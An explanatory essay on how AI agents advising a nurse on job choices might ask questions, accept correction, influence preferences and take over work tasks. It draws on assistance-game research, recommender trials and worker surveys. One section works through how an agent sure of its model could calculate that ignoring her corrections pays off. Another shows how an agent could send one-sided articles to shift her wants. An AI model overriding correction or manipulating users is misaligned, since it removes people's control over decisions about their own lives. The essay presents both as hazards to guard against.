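Suppose the agent has narrowed *v*, the yearly value of ward work to her, to two possibilities. It is 70 per cent sure that *v* is $12,000. In that case the ward offer is worth $4,000 a year more to her than the claims offer, even with its lower salary. Otherwise *v* is zero and the ward offer is worth $8,000 less. If the agent chooses the ward at once, her average gain over the claims job is:

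0.7 × $4,000 − 0.3 × $8,000 = $400

If it asks first and she answers truthfully, it chooses the ward only when she wants it, and the average gain is:

0.7 × $4,000 + 0.3 × $0 = $2,800

The answer is therefore worth $2,400. It is worth so much because the agent was only just sure enough to guess the ward. It was 70 per cent sure, and the ward is the better guess only if the agent is more than two-thirds sure.

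People also give wrong answers, because they are tired or haven't thought about the question. If people answer at random 30 per cent of the time, as Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated, about 15 per cent of their answers are wrong. The table assumes that the nurse is wrong one time in five, whichever job she really wants.

| What she really wants | What she says | Probability | What the agent picks | Gain |
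|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Ward | 0.56 | Ward | $4,000 |
| Ward | Claims | 0.14 | Claims | $0 |
| Claims | Ward | 0.06 | Ward | −$8,000 |
| Claims | Claims | 0.24 | Claims | $0 |

The average gain is 0.56 × $4,000 − 0.06 × $8,000, or $1,760. That is still $1,360 more than choosing without asking. Asking would stop being useful only if she were wrong about 46 per cent of the time.

### When to leave her alone

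Asking a question helps only if some answer would change what the agent does. Suppose the agent is already 95 per cent sure that she wants the ward, and one in five of her answers is wrong. If she said "claims", the agent would still be 83 per cent sure and would still recommend the ward. With answers this unreliable, asking helps only when the agent is already between 33 and 89 per cent sure that she wants the ward.

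Small decisions don't justify a question either. If the agent is choosing which of two adverts to show her first, the stakes might be $4 and $8 instead of $4,000 and $8,000. A truthful answer would then be worth $2.40, which is less than the cost of five minutes of her time, about $3.20 at her hourly pay.

Asking can also be wasteful when she can easily correct a mistake. Suppose the agent drafts a letter accepting the ward offer and shows it to her before sending it. If she wants the claims job, as she does in 30 per cent of cases, telling the agent to start again takes, say, $10 worth of her time, so the average cost is $3. A question takes $5 worth of her time in every case, so drafting first is slightly better. If the agent sent the letter without showing her, a mistake could lose her the claims job, and the question would be well worth $5.

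*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a language-model agent that decides during a conversation whether to ask the user a question or act. It keeps a few guesses, in ordinary language, about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's answer under each guess and scores the best action it could then take. It asks only if the expected score, minus a penalty for taking the user's time, is higher than the score for acting immediately.

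A common alternative, asking whichever question most reduces the agent's uncertainty, can produce questions that don't help. The agent could be very unsure whether the nurse prefers early or late shifts, but the answer would be no use if neither employer lets her choose. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that aimed to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the original, with about the same accuracy.

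In a second test, agents carried out household cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when it had other users' preferences as examples. An agent trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an agent that always asked.

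When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. This result comes from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. With ordinary prompting, the more capable GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once it reasoned at length before replying, which suggests that extra reasoning alone doesn't make an agent ask when it should.

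Language models played all the users in these tests. Human judges agreed with the simulated users in 72 of 89 cases about whether to accept an answer, but real people get bored or change the subject. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful because it makes a later question possible.

### The assistance game

REVOIR treats a conversation as an assistance game, a formal model in which a machine serves a person's reward function without knowing it at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot. The definition lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to each player, the way those actions change the world, and a discount on later rewards. At each step both players receive the same reward:

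*R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; *θ*)

Here *s* is the state, *a*<sup>H</sup> and *a*<sup>R</sup> are the human's and the robot's actions, and *θ* (theta) is a set of numbers describing what the human wants. Only the human knows *θ*. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of *θ*, like the agent's 70 per cent.

The robot always aims to get the human what she wants, so it doesn't take on her wants as its own. If it learns that she likes coffee in the morning, it should make her a cup, not want one itself. Because they share the reward, both gain when the robot learns *θ*, so the human has a reason to teach it.

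An example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows that a person teaching a robot what she wants can appear to be making a mistake. She makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that concluded that she prefers paperclips would then make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

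Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people act as if nobody were learning from them. The nurse might save an advert for a job she would never take, to show the agent that she likes its hours. An agent that assumed she wanted every job she saved would misread her. But the ideal solution to the game assumes that the two players have agreed in advance how to interpret each other's actions, and the nurse and her agent haven't.

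### Why uncertainty makes a machine accept correction

Suppose the agent is about to accept the ward offer for the nurse and she tells it to stop. If her corrections are truthful, an agent that obeys them expects a gain of $2,800, compared with $400 if it ignores them. An agent built to maximise pay has no such reason to obey, because it learns nothing from her objection about which job pays more.

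This reason disappears as the agent becomes more certain. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that she wants the ward and believes that one in five of her corrections is a mistake. It calculates that obeying her brings an average gain of $3,152 and ignoring her brings $3,880. If the 99 per cent is justified, she is better off on average when the agent ignores her. If the figure comes from a bad model of nurses, the agent can't tell from the calculation, and it overrides her when it should obey.

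The agent also considers only two values of *v*, so if the nurse wants to leave nursing altogether, it would read whatever she said as support for one value or the other. Its reading of a correction depends on assumptions about how people make mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann found it can't learn from behaviour alone. So a designer shouldn't rely on the agent's uncertainty to keep it obedient. A fixed rule that the nurse must approve anything hard to undo protects her even when the agent is confidently wrong.

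### Scaling up the method

Finding the best strategy in an assistance game is very slow because the agent has to plan for every value of *θ* it considers possible. Earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used more than 10<sup>400</sup> in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant has to work out the plan from the person's actions in order to help.

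A standard learning algorithm failed at this because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses one part of its neural network to predict the plan and another to predict the person's next action, and it searches for a good move using both predictions. It built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the number of blocks a simulated builder had to place or remove from 245 to 179.

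Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate human helpers and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

These results depended on a realistic model of the human. Simulated builders that played almost perfectly were poor predictors of what real players did. The best models combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded games by five people. An assistant also gets hundreds of small clues and a visible goal when it helps build a house, but few clues and no agreed picture of the result when it helps with a career decision. Laidlaw and colleagues left applying their method to language models for later work, and REVOIR is one step in that direction.

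Two papers from July 2026 address the slow calculations. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the game exactly for problems where a single step settles what the person wants. The nurse's choice would qualify if one truthful answer settled it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person and the assistant both learn over many rounds, and in the long run they are guaranteed at least about 63 per cent of the best possible reward. The guarantee is of little use to someone who changes jobs every few years, but it could suit an agent that arranges the nurse's shifts every week.

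### What job recommenders aim at

Recommenders already advise large numbers of job seekers, and what they learn depends on what their designers train them to predict. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports, from published descriptions, that Indeed's system predicts clicks and applications, LinkedIn's predicts applications and saved adverts, and systems that economists have tested often predict hires.

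Bied and colleagues argue that none of these is what a job seeker needs. Showing her an advert helps only if she applies, gets the job and is better off in it. In their model, the value of showing an advert is proportional to:

*p* × (−ln(1 − *a*))

Here *p* is her chance of getting the job if she applies, and *a* is the chance that she applies. People are more likely to apply for jobs they would gain more from, so *a* reflects how much better the job is than her alternatives. The table uses invented numbers for three adverts the nurse might see.

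| Advert | Chance she applies | Chance of success if she applies | Value × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous children's hospital | 50% | 2% | 13.9 |
| Local hospital ward | 20% | 10% | 22.3 |
| Night shifts at a care home | 2% | 30% | 6.1 |

A recommender trained on applications would put the famous hospital first, and one that ranked jobs only by her chance of success would put the care home first, but she gains most from seeing the local ward. The formula assumes that she knows her chances and judges the jobs correctly, and it ignores competition from other applicants. If the agent showed every nurse in the city the same local ward, each nurse's chance of getting the job would fall.

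Bied and colleagues tested several job recommendation systems with France Travail, the French public employment service. Each job seeker saw ten vacancies chosen by a randomly assigned system, with 18,947 people taking part in March 2022 and 30,973 in June 2023. One system learned from past hires. Another matched vacancies to the search criteria people gave when they registered. It used the same weights for everyone, basing about two-thirds of the score on occupation and skills and 7 per cent on the lowest wage a person would accept.

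The system trained on hires and the system that ranked vacancies by stated criteria disagreed almost completely. On average, the first system's top choice came 2,027th in the second system's ranking. In the first trial, people clicked on 4.2 per cent of the vacancies chosen by stated criteria and applied to 0.45 per cent. An equal mixture of the two systems raised clicks by 15 per cent and got the best ratings.

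The second trial added a system trained on applications and one that combined hires, applications and stated criteria. People were about twice as likely to apply to a vacancy chosen by these systems as to one chosen by stated criteria. The trial was too small to show whether more people found work, because only about 0.4 per thousand recommendations in the stated-criteria group led to a hire.

The combined system came closest to the ideal ranking on the researchers' measure of benefit to job seekers, and the application-trained system was not far behind. But the measure comes from the researchers' own model and uses the scores of the systems they were testing, and nobody checked whether people ended up in jobs they liked. The poor result for stated criteria is also weak evidence about whether asking people what they want works, since a few registration questions with fixed weights are a crude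 way to ask.

The largest test used people's click histories. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, trained a recommender on these histories and ran a randomised trial with 59 million recommendations on Sweden's largest online job board. People who received the recommendations were more likely to click on the recommended jobs and apply for them. A later abstract, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, reports that their employment was 0.6 per cent higher, or about three more people in work for every 500 who would have had work anyway. Even a small gain matters to an employment service because the recommendations cost little, but employment doesn't measure how well the jobs suited people.

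Other trials suggested occupations instead of vacancies. In a trial of over 1,250 job seekers, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) found that suggestions based on past experience or on a skills test both tended to improve people's chances of finding work. The skills test helped most when people had little experience or had been in jobs that didn't suit them. Belot, Kircher and Muller, in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, found gains in stable employment and earnings among long-term unemployed people in the UK, which were statistically significant for those who used the search platform at least once. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, tested a French website with tips and suggestions in a trial of 212,277 people and found only modest effects on how they searched.

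### Advice that changes what she wants

Recommenders increasingly explain their recommendations as well. In 2023, Indeed started using OpenAI's models to tell people why it was recommending a job, and it has gone from sending 1 million of these messages a day to 20 million. A good explanation can correct a misunderstanding about a job, but it can also persuade someone to want the job.

Assistance games cannot represent this because they treat *θ* as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) presents a model in which a person's reward function can change and the machine can influence it. The same event can then be good according to her current wants and bad according to her later ones. The table uses invented scores to illustrate the difficulty.

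| Plan | Score by her wants now | Score by her wants next year |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the ward | 5 | 5 |
| Retrain as a midwife and come to love it | 3 | 9 |
| Read a year of one-sided articles about the ward, then move to claims | 3 | 9 |

An agent that goes by what she will want next year has a reason to send her the articles. An agent that goes by what she wants today leaves her alone, but never suggests midwifery. An agent that requires both scores to improve rejects both plans. Since the last two plans have identical scores, no rule based on the scores alone can encourage one and forbid the other.

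Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for cases where an AI system can change what people want, and find that each either allows influence people would object to or is too cautious to be practical. They also show that existing training methods can reward a system for influencing people in questionable ways. This result is about incentives in a formal model, so it doesn't show how often real career agents change what people want.

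One reply is that an agent can't avoid influencing people, so designers should judge how it does so. The purpose workshop that Ashraf and colleagues studied changed people's priorities, and few would call it manipulation. The midwifery course differs from the articles because the nurse would know what it was for, while the articles work only if she doesn't notice that they are one-sided. An agent could therefore follow rules about how it influences her, such as giving her the evidence on both sides and telling her when it is trying to persuade her. It could also keep a dated record of what she said she wanted, so she can see how her answers have changed.

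This helps with deliberate manipulation but less with gradual change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences by interacting with a system, and that preferences exist at several levels, from momentary wishes to long-term commitments. The nurse may want a quiet evening, a better rota and a life spent caring for people, and it isn't obvious which an agent should put first when they conflict.

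### Whether to aim at preferences at all

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that AI alignment should stop treating preferences as basic, whether as a description of people, as something to infer from behaviour or as the standard of what is good for them. It criticises the view that a machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.

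The nurse's case shows why this might matter. She prefers the ward because she thinks her patients need her and because she promised a colleague she would stay. If the hospital plans to close the ward, the first reason no longer applies, but an agent given only the figure *v* = $12,000 has no basis for reconsidering. She may also have low expectations after years of bad managers, in which case an agent that meets them perfectly won't do her much good.

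Defenders of preferences can answer that all this belongs in a better model of what she wants. The agent can ask for her reasons and give more weight to what she would choose if she were well informed. They also have a strong objection to the alternative, which is that if the agent doesn't aim at her preferences, somebody else has to decide what is good for her. A designer who thinks nursing is a noble calling could then build an agent that keeps her in a job paying $72,000 a year. Supporters of preference-based alignment already accept many of the practical difficulties, including that preferences change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

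The two sides may be closer in practice than in theory. Tan Zhi-Xuan also worked on REVOIR, which gives the machine the same reward as its user. A designer could keep the calculation of when to ask, but within limits like those people expect of a human careers adviser. Such an adviser shouldn't hide a vacancy or flatter a client into a decision, even if the client would end up satisfied. Someone still has to choose the limits, and the nurse should have a say.

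### When the employer pays

In an assistance game the machine has no interests of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with employment, where employers must design incentives for workers who have their own desires. A machine would serve its user perfectly if designers could write down the right reward function. The contrast assumes that the machine serves the person who uses it. Bied and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption in their employment service, which maximises the welfare of job seekers and leaves employers out.

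Suppose the hospital provides the nurse's agent, and filling the ward post is worth $15,000 to the hospital. If the agent doesn't ask, it recommends the ward, and the hospital gets its nurse if she follows the advice. If the agent asks, there is a 30 per cent chance that she says she would rather have the claims job, so asking costs the hospital $4,500 on average. An agent that serves only the hospital would therefore do better not to ask, even though asking would gain the nurse $2,400.

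An agent could instead serve both sides. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that acts for several people with different interests and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. If the nurse would lose $8,000 by taking the ward job and the hospital would gain $15,000, the machine would favour the ward job because the combined gain is $7,000, even though the nurse would be worse off. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate. If the job were worth only $5,000 to the hospital, the hospital could still get its way by claiming $15,000.

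Fickinger and colleagues look at whether people mislead the machine less when they lose something by doing so. In the nurse's case, the agent could advise the hospital to raise its offer by $9,000. If filling the post is worth $15,000 to the hospital, it gains $6,000, and she is $1,000 better off on the ward than at the claims desk. If it is worth only $5,000, the hospital will refuse, and she should take the claims job. In either case, the agent does not have to persuade her to accept a worse job.

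Their model doesn't include a client who pays for the machine, can replace it and sees its records. The nurse can't see what the agent is maximising, and on most days its advice would look the same whether it served her or the hospital. If she suspects that it reports to the hospital, she may hide her priorities, as Hanson would predict, so even an honest agent would learn less by asking her.

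## Choosing which tasks to hand to an AI agent

An agent that only advises the nurse leaves both jobs as they were, but one that does part of her work changes what she gets from her job. The same amount of automation can make a job better or worse, depending on which tasks the agent takes over.

Suppose a hospital clinician works 36 hours a week. She finds 24 of them worthwhile, including those spent with patients and interpreting test results, and spends the other 12 on records. Suppose also that the job's meaning score is the share of her hours she finds worthwhile, and that it has a weight of 0.3 in her utility. If an agent takes over six hours of records and she spends them with patients, the score rises from 24/36 to 30/36. This adds 0.05 to her utility, about as much as a 5 per cent pay rise. If the agent instead takes over six hours of interpreting tests and she spends them checking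 its answers, which bores her, the score falls to 18/36, which is about as bad for her as a 5 per cent pay cut. Counting automated hours would not distinguish the two cases, because the agent takes over six hours in both.

### What 1,500 workers would hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University, is the largest study of which tasks workers want to keep. The researchers surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. They took the tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, and kept only those that people can do on a computer and do at least once a month, so the method suits a nurse's record-keeping better than her bedside care.

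Each worker first talked about their job in a short recorded interview. Before rating a task, they confirmed that they knew it well and considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their job. They then imagined an AI system that could do the task completely and rated how much they wanted it to do so, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of the 844 tasks. About 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more and 6 per cent averaged 2 or less. The rest fell in between, where an average is hard to interpret, because a task scores 3 if every worker wants moderate help and also if half want to be rid of it and half want to keep it. The averages are also imprecise. The researchers collected 7,016 ratings before they dropped some occupations, which leaves at most about eight per task. If ratings of a task typically differ from the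 average by 1.2 points, an average of eight ratings has a standard error of about 0.4, enough to put many tasks on the wrong side of 3.

When workers rated a task 3 or higher, their most common reason was that automating it would free up time for high-value work (69 per cent of cases). They cited repetitiveness and the chance of better quality in 47 per cent of cases each, and stress in about a quarter. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) or tasks whose automation might put them out of work (−0.22). In arts, design and media, only 17 per cent of tasks averaged above 3.

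In the recorded interviews, 28 per cent of workers expressed fears or negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45 per cent distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23 per cent feared that it would replace them and 16 per cent felt that it lacked human qualities. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the university's news summary, presents these as shares of everyone surveyed, but only about one worker in eight (0.28 × 0.45) expressed distrust. The interview question was about how people imagined using AI, though, so some may have had worries that they didn't mention.

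### Wanting a task and being needed for it

Shao and colleagues also asked workers to rate tasks on what they call the Human Agency Scale. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, at H3 person and agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Only editors mostly chose H5.

The researchers also put both questions to 52 AI experts, with at least two rating each task. Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 27 per cent of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary for 47.5 per cent of tasks, and a lower level for the remaining quarter.

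Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration the task would need to go well, which is a judgement about AI, but they describe the answers as the level of involvement workers desire. The nurse may believe that an agent could write to a patient's family without her and still want to write the letter herself, so an agent would be wrong to take her answer of H1 as permission. The question about automation is a safer guide, because workers are told to assume that the system works and say only what they want.

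### Four zones and where the money goes

Crossing workers' wishes with the experts' ratings of what AI could do gives four zones. The nursing tasks in the table are invented illustrations.

| | AI can do it | AI can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want to hand it over | "Green light": typing up vital signs | "R&D opportunity": finding cover for a missed shift |
| Workers want to keep it | "Red light": interpreting routine tests | "Low priority": answering a frightened relative's messages |

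Wishes and capability were only weakly correlated, at 0.17. The experts agreed only moderately about capability, scoring about 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The capability ratings date from the first half of 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. As they improve, tasks move from the right-hand column to the left. The messages to relatives would then go from "low priority" to "red light" even if nurses' preferences stayed the same, so designers can't assume that low-priority tasks will never become a problem.

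To see where investment was going, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match descriptions of companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to tasks. The two zones of tasks that workers would rather keep held 41.0 per cent of the matches. The researchers call this a critical mismatch, but the matches were spread fairly evenly across zones, with no significant difference in the number of companies per task. Start-ups seem to have ignored workers' wishes rather than gone against them. That would make sense if they were designing for the employers who pay for the software, and an agent built that way serves the employer's objective.

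Chatbot use didn't follow workers' wishes either. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26 per cent of use of Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, in December 2024 and January 2025. This evidence is limited, because the share would be small anyway if few people work in those occupations.

### Whether AI reaches the enjoyable tasks first

Workers in the Stanford study wanted to keep the tasks they enjoyed. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI is most likely to affect those tasks. They had 202 American workers rate 171 familiar tasks on 33 questions about meaning, including whether a task felt pointless, made them happy or left them free to decide how to do it. They then used GPT-4o to produce ratings for 10,131 tasks, and compared tasks likely to be "exposed" to AI, meaning that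 current or near-term systems could do them or greatly speed them up, with other tasks.

Exposed tasks differed clearly from the others on seven of the 33 questions. They scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, and lower on emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. If this pattern holds for the nurse, an agent is more likely to affect her work on test results than her conversations with patients.

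The title overstates the results. A difference counted as clear if it passed a statistical test and was at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale. That is a small gap, although gaps were often much larger within particular sectors. None of the seven clear differences was on a question about pointlessness, so exposed tasks were not clearly more or less pointless than the others. Exposure is estimated from patents, which record what inventors are working on, so it doesn't show that an employer has handed a task to a machine or that a worker has lost it.

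A more hopeful result from the same survey is that workers had a stronger wish to hand over tasks that felt pointless. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) combined five of the questions, which draw on David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", into one score for how pointless a task feels. When the score was one standard deviation higher, workers' wish to hand over the task was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale. They also thought such tasks needed less human involvement. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording patients' information and vital signs less so.

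These two papers can both be right, since one is about which tasks AI can do and the other is about which tasks people would give it. But they use the same 202 workers and 171 tasks, so neither independently confirms the other. Each worker also rated how pointless the tasks were and how much they wanted to delegate them in one sitting, so someone fed up with their job that day might have scored both high.

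A task that feels pointless may still be necessary. Ghia and colleagues found high scores for processing loan applications and for drafting and reviewing legal documents, and they warn that such tasks may exist for compliance or accountability. The nurse may be glad to stop recording vital signs, but a colleague on the night shift depends on those numbers. Her wish to stop is a good reason to hand over the task, but it isn't evidence that the agent will do it accurately.

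### A polite agent or a blunt one

A worker may be happy to share a task with an agent and still dislike how the agent behaves. Ranjit and colleagues asked the workers which of two opposite traits an AI system should have for each task, and asked 197 developers which they would build in. Workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant, practical and flexible, while developers leaned towards polite, strict, imaginative and determined. The two groups differed most on straightforward versus polite, with a significant gap in 16 sectors that averaged 1.6 points out of five. Both groups wanted systems that were personalised and open to challenge.

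Strictness mattered most in fields with many exceptions, such as education and social services. On a hospital ward, a strict agent might refuse to save a record until every field is full, even though the patient arrived unconscious and without papers. But the developers only said what they would design for someone else's task, and nobody examined the products they had built. Most of the developers worked in software, data, IT infrastructure or AI engineering.

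### Ratings that a model supplied

Most of the ratings behind these comparisons came from GPT-4o, which the researchers told to answer as a worker or a developer in a given occupation. When they checked its ratings, they found that these differed from a worker's by 1.10 points on average, while workers differed from each other by about 1.02.

Agreement among the workers, on a scale that runs up to 1, rose from 0.634 to 0.742 when GPT-4o was added as an extra rater. When the researchers shuffled GPT-4o's ratings so that they no longer matched the right tasks, adding them still raised agreement by 0.079, nearly three-quarters of the original gain of 0.108. GPT-4o's ratings did contain real information about the tasks, but much less than the original gain suggests.

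When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the comparison with human ratings alone, six of the seven differences held up, all except creativity. The claim that AI reaches creative tasks first therefore depends on GPT-4o's ratings of which tasks are creative, though 171 tasks may be too few to detect a small difference. The findings about happiness and freedom are better supported. The widest gap between workers and developers, over politeness, was also almost unchanged in the human ratings.

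The researchers add that GPT-4o's ratings are more uniform and more optimistic than people's in some sectors. Language models are better at predicting averages than individual answers, as Ahn and colleagues found with surveys. A designer could use the 10,131 ratings to decide which tasks to ask nurses about first, but not to decide which ones a particular nurse would like to keep.

### What people say they do with AI

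People may also misjudge or misreport how they share work with AI. Anthropic (2025) used Claude to interview 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work, for 10 to 15 minutes each. They generally wanted to keep the tasks that define their professional identity and hand over routine ones. People may want to keep a task for reasons of identity even if they don't enjoy it. The nurse may find test results tedious and still feel that interpreting them is what makes her a nurse.

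Of the interviewees, 65 per cent said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35 per cent said that it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, the corresponding figures were 47 and 49 per cent. Anthropic suggests that the interviewees may have been a different kind of user, may have reworked Claude's output after the chat ended, or may see their own habits as more collaborative than they are.

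The two sets of figures also count different things, people in one case and uses in the other. Suppose the 65 per cent who mainly collaborate with AI do so in 60 per cent of their conversations, and everyone else in 23 per cent. Then 47 per cent of all conversations would be collaborative (0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.23), even if everyone reported their use accurately.

Usage has since shifted towards collaboration. Anthropic (2026) put collaboration at 52 per cent of conversations in November 2025 and automation at 45. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found another slight rise in collaboration in February, to 53 per cent according to the trade news site PPC Land. That narrows the gap with the interviews from 18 percentage points to 12. The earlier figures covered only one period, which was not enough to show that people secretly want automation. Anthropic also reports that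 automation still dominates when companies connect their own software to Claude. Workers may have had no say in those uses.

The interviews give a better reason to doubt stated wishes. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist described the split as 60 per cent AI and 40 per cent their own ideas. An agent that offers a complete draft every time could take over a task that its user sincerely wanted to keep. The interviewees came from crowdworking sites and knew that an AI was asking the questions, so the shares may not hold for professionals in general.

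### Wishes after some experience

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, gave 289 American adults nine scenarios each, drawn from 45 across work and private life. People were more willing to hand a task to an AI agent if they had already used AI for it, trusted the agent or expected to save money. They were less willing if they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. In their written answers, people often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept the final say.

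This doesn't show that experience changes people's minds, because people who want to be rid of a task are the most likely to have tried AI on it. Following the same workers for a year or two would help to separate the two explanations. Repeating the Stanford survey, which Shao and colleagues call essential for tracking long-term trends, would at least show whether opinions have changed.

Experience with AI seems to do less to ease people's wider worries. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a national survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 62 per cent of American adults expect most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling. It also found that 65 per cent agree that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful, compared with 61 per cent of those who had used a chatbot in the previous week. The 65 per cent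 figure includes the chatbot users, so the gap between users and non-users is somewhat wider than four points, but it is probably still modest.

The 65 per cent accept a link between meaning and dignity, but that does not mean they expect AI to break it. Two-thirds of workers in the survey were comfortable using AI at work or would be with more training. Seventy per cent of workers called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. Jacobs found that only a third of workers are attached to their jobs mainly by meaning and purpose, but work can still give purpose to someone who is mainly there for the pay.

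### Where the saved time goes

The most common reason for wanting automation was more time for better work, but there is little sign yet that people get it. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports for the polling company Gallup that frequent users of AI spend less time searching and writing, though most report no change in how much they collaborate or in mental effort. According to The News International's *27% of workers say AI replaces some job tasks*, a poll by Ipsos and the research organisation Epoch AI found that 27 per cent of employed users say AI now does some of their tasks and 21 per cent say it has let them take on new ones. These are people's own estimates, and the polls don't measure whether the new tasks are better than the old ones.

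The benefit to the nurse depends on who decides how to use the six hours. If the hospital gives her more patients, and so more records, the agent may change her week very little. Anyone asking whether she wants to hand over her records should therefore say what she would do instead. She might agree if the time went to her patients but refuse if it went to a second ward's paperwork.

### Turning wishes into a target

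Researchers are already turning survey answers like these into objectives for AI development. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) proposes a way to weight the questions in AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers compete on, and uses the Stanford ratings as a stand-in for workers' welfare. It groups tasks into broad activities, such as scheduling work, and scores each activity by the share of its tasks with an average rating of at least 3.5.

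This is a proxy objective, and the cut-off discards much of what workers said. Suppose every task in one activity averages 3.4, while half the tasks in another average 3.6 and the rest average 1. The first activity scores zero and the second scores 0.5, although workers on the whole would much rather hand over the first. Developers who followed these scores would work on the second, and might automate the tasks that average 1, which workers most want to keep.

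An agent that works with one person can ask her directly about each task. Ranjit and colleagues suggest letting workers switch AI on or off for each stage of a task and mark the parts they want to do themselves. For creative work, they suggest that the person write a rough version before the agent offers anything, which might have helped the artist who ended up with 40 per cent of the ideas. Ghia and colleagues suggest tracking how often people override the agent on tasks that should need little of their attention. If the nurse keeps correcting the agent's records, either the agent is doing them badly or she cares about them more than she said.

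Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to automate before workers have any say. They propose formal consultation, collective bargaining, and technology representatives who can see how a system allocates and evaluates work. Individual settings can't replace these measures, because a nurse who ticks "I want to do this part myself" gains nothing if the hospital has already cut staffing on the assumption that the agent will do it.
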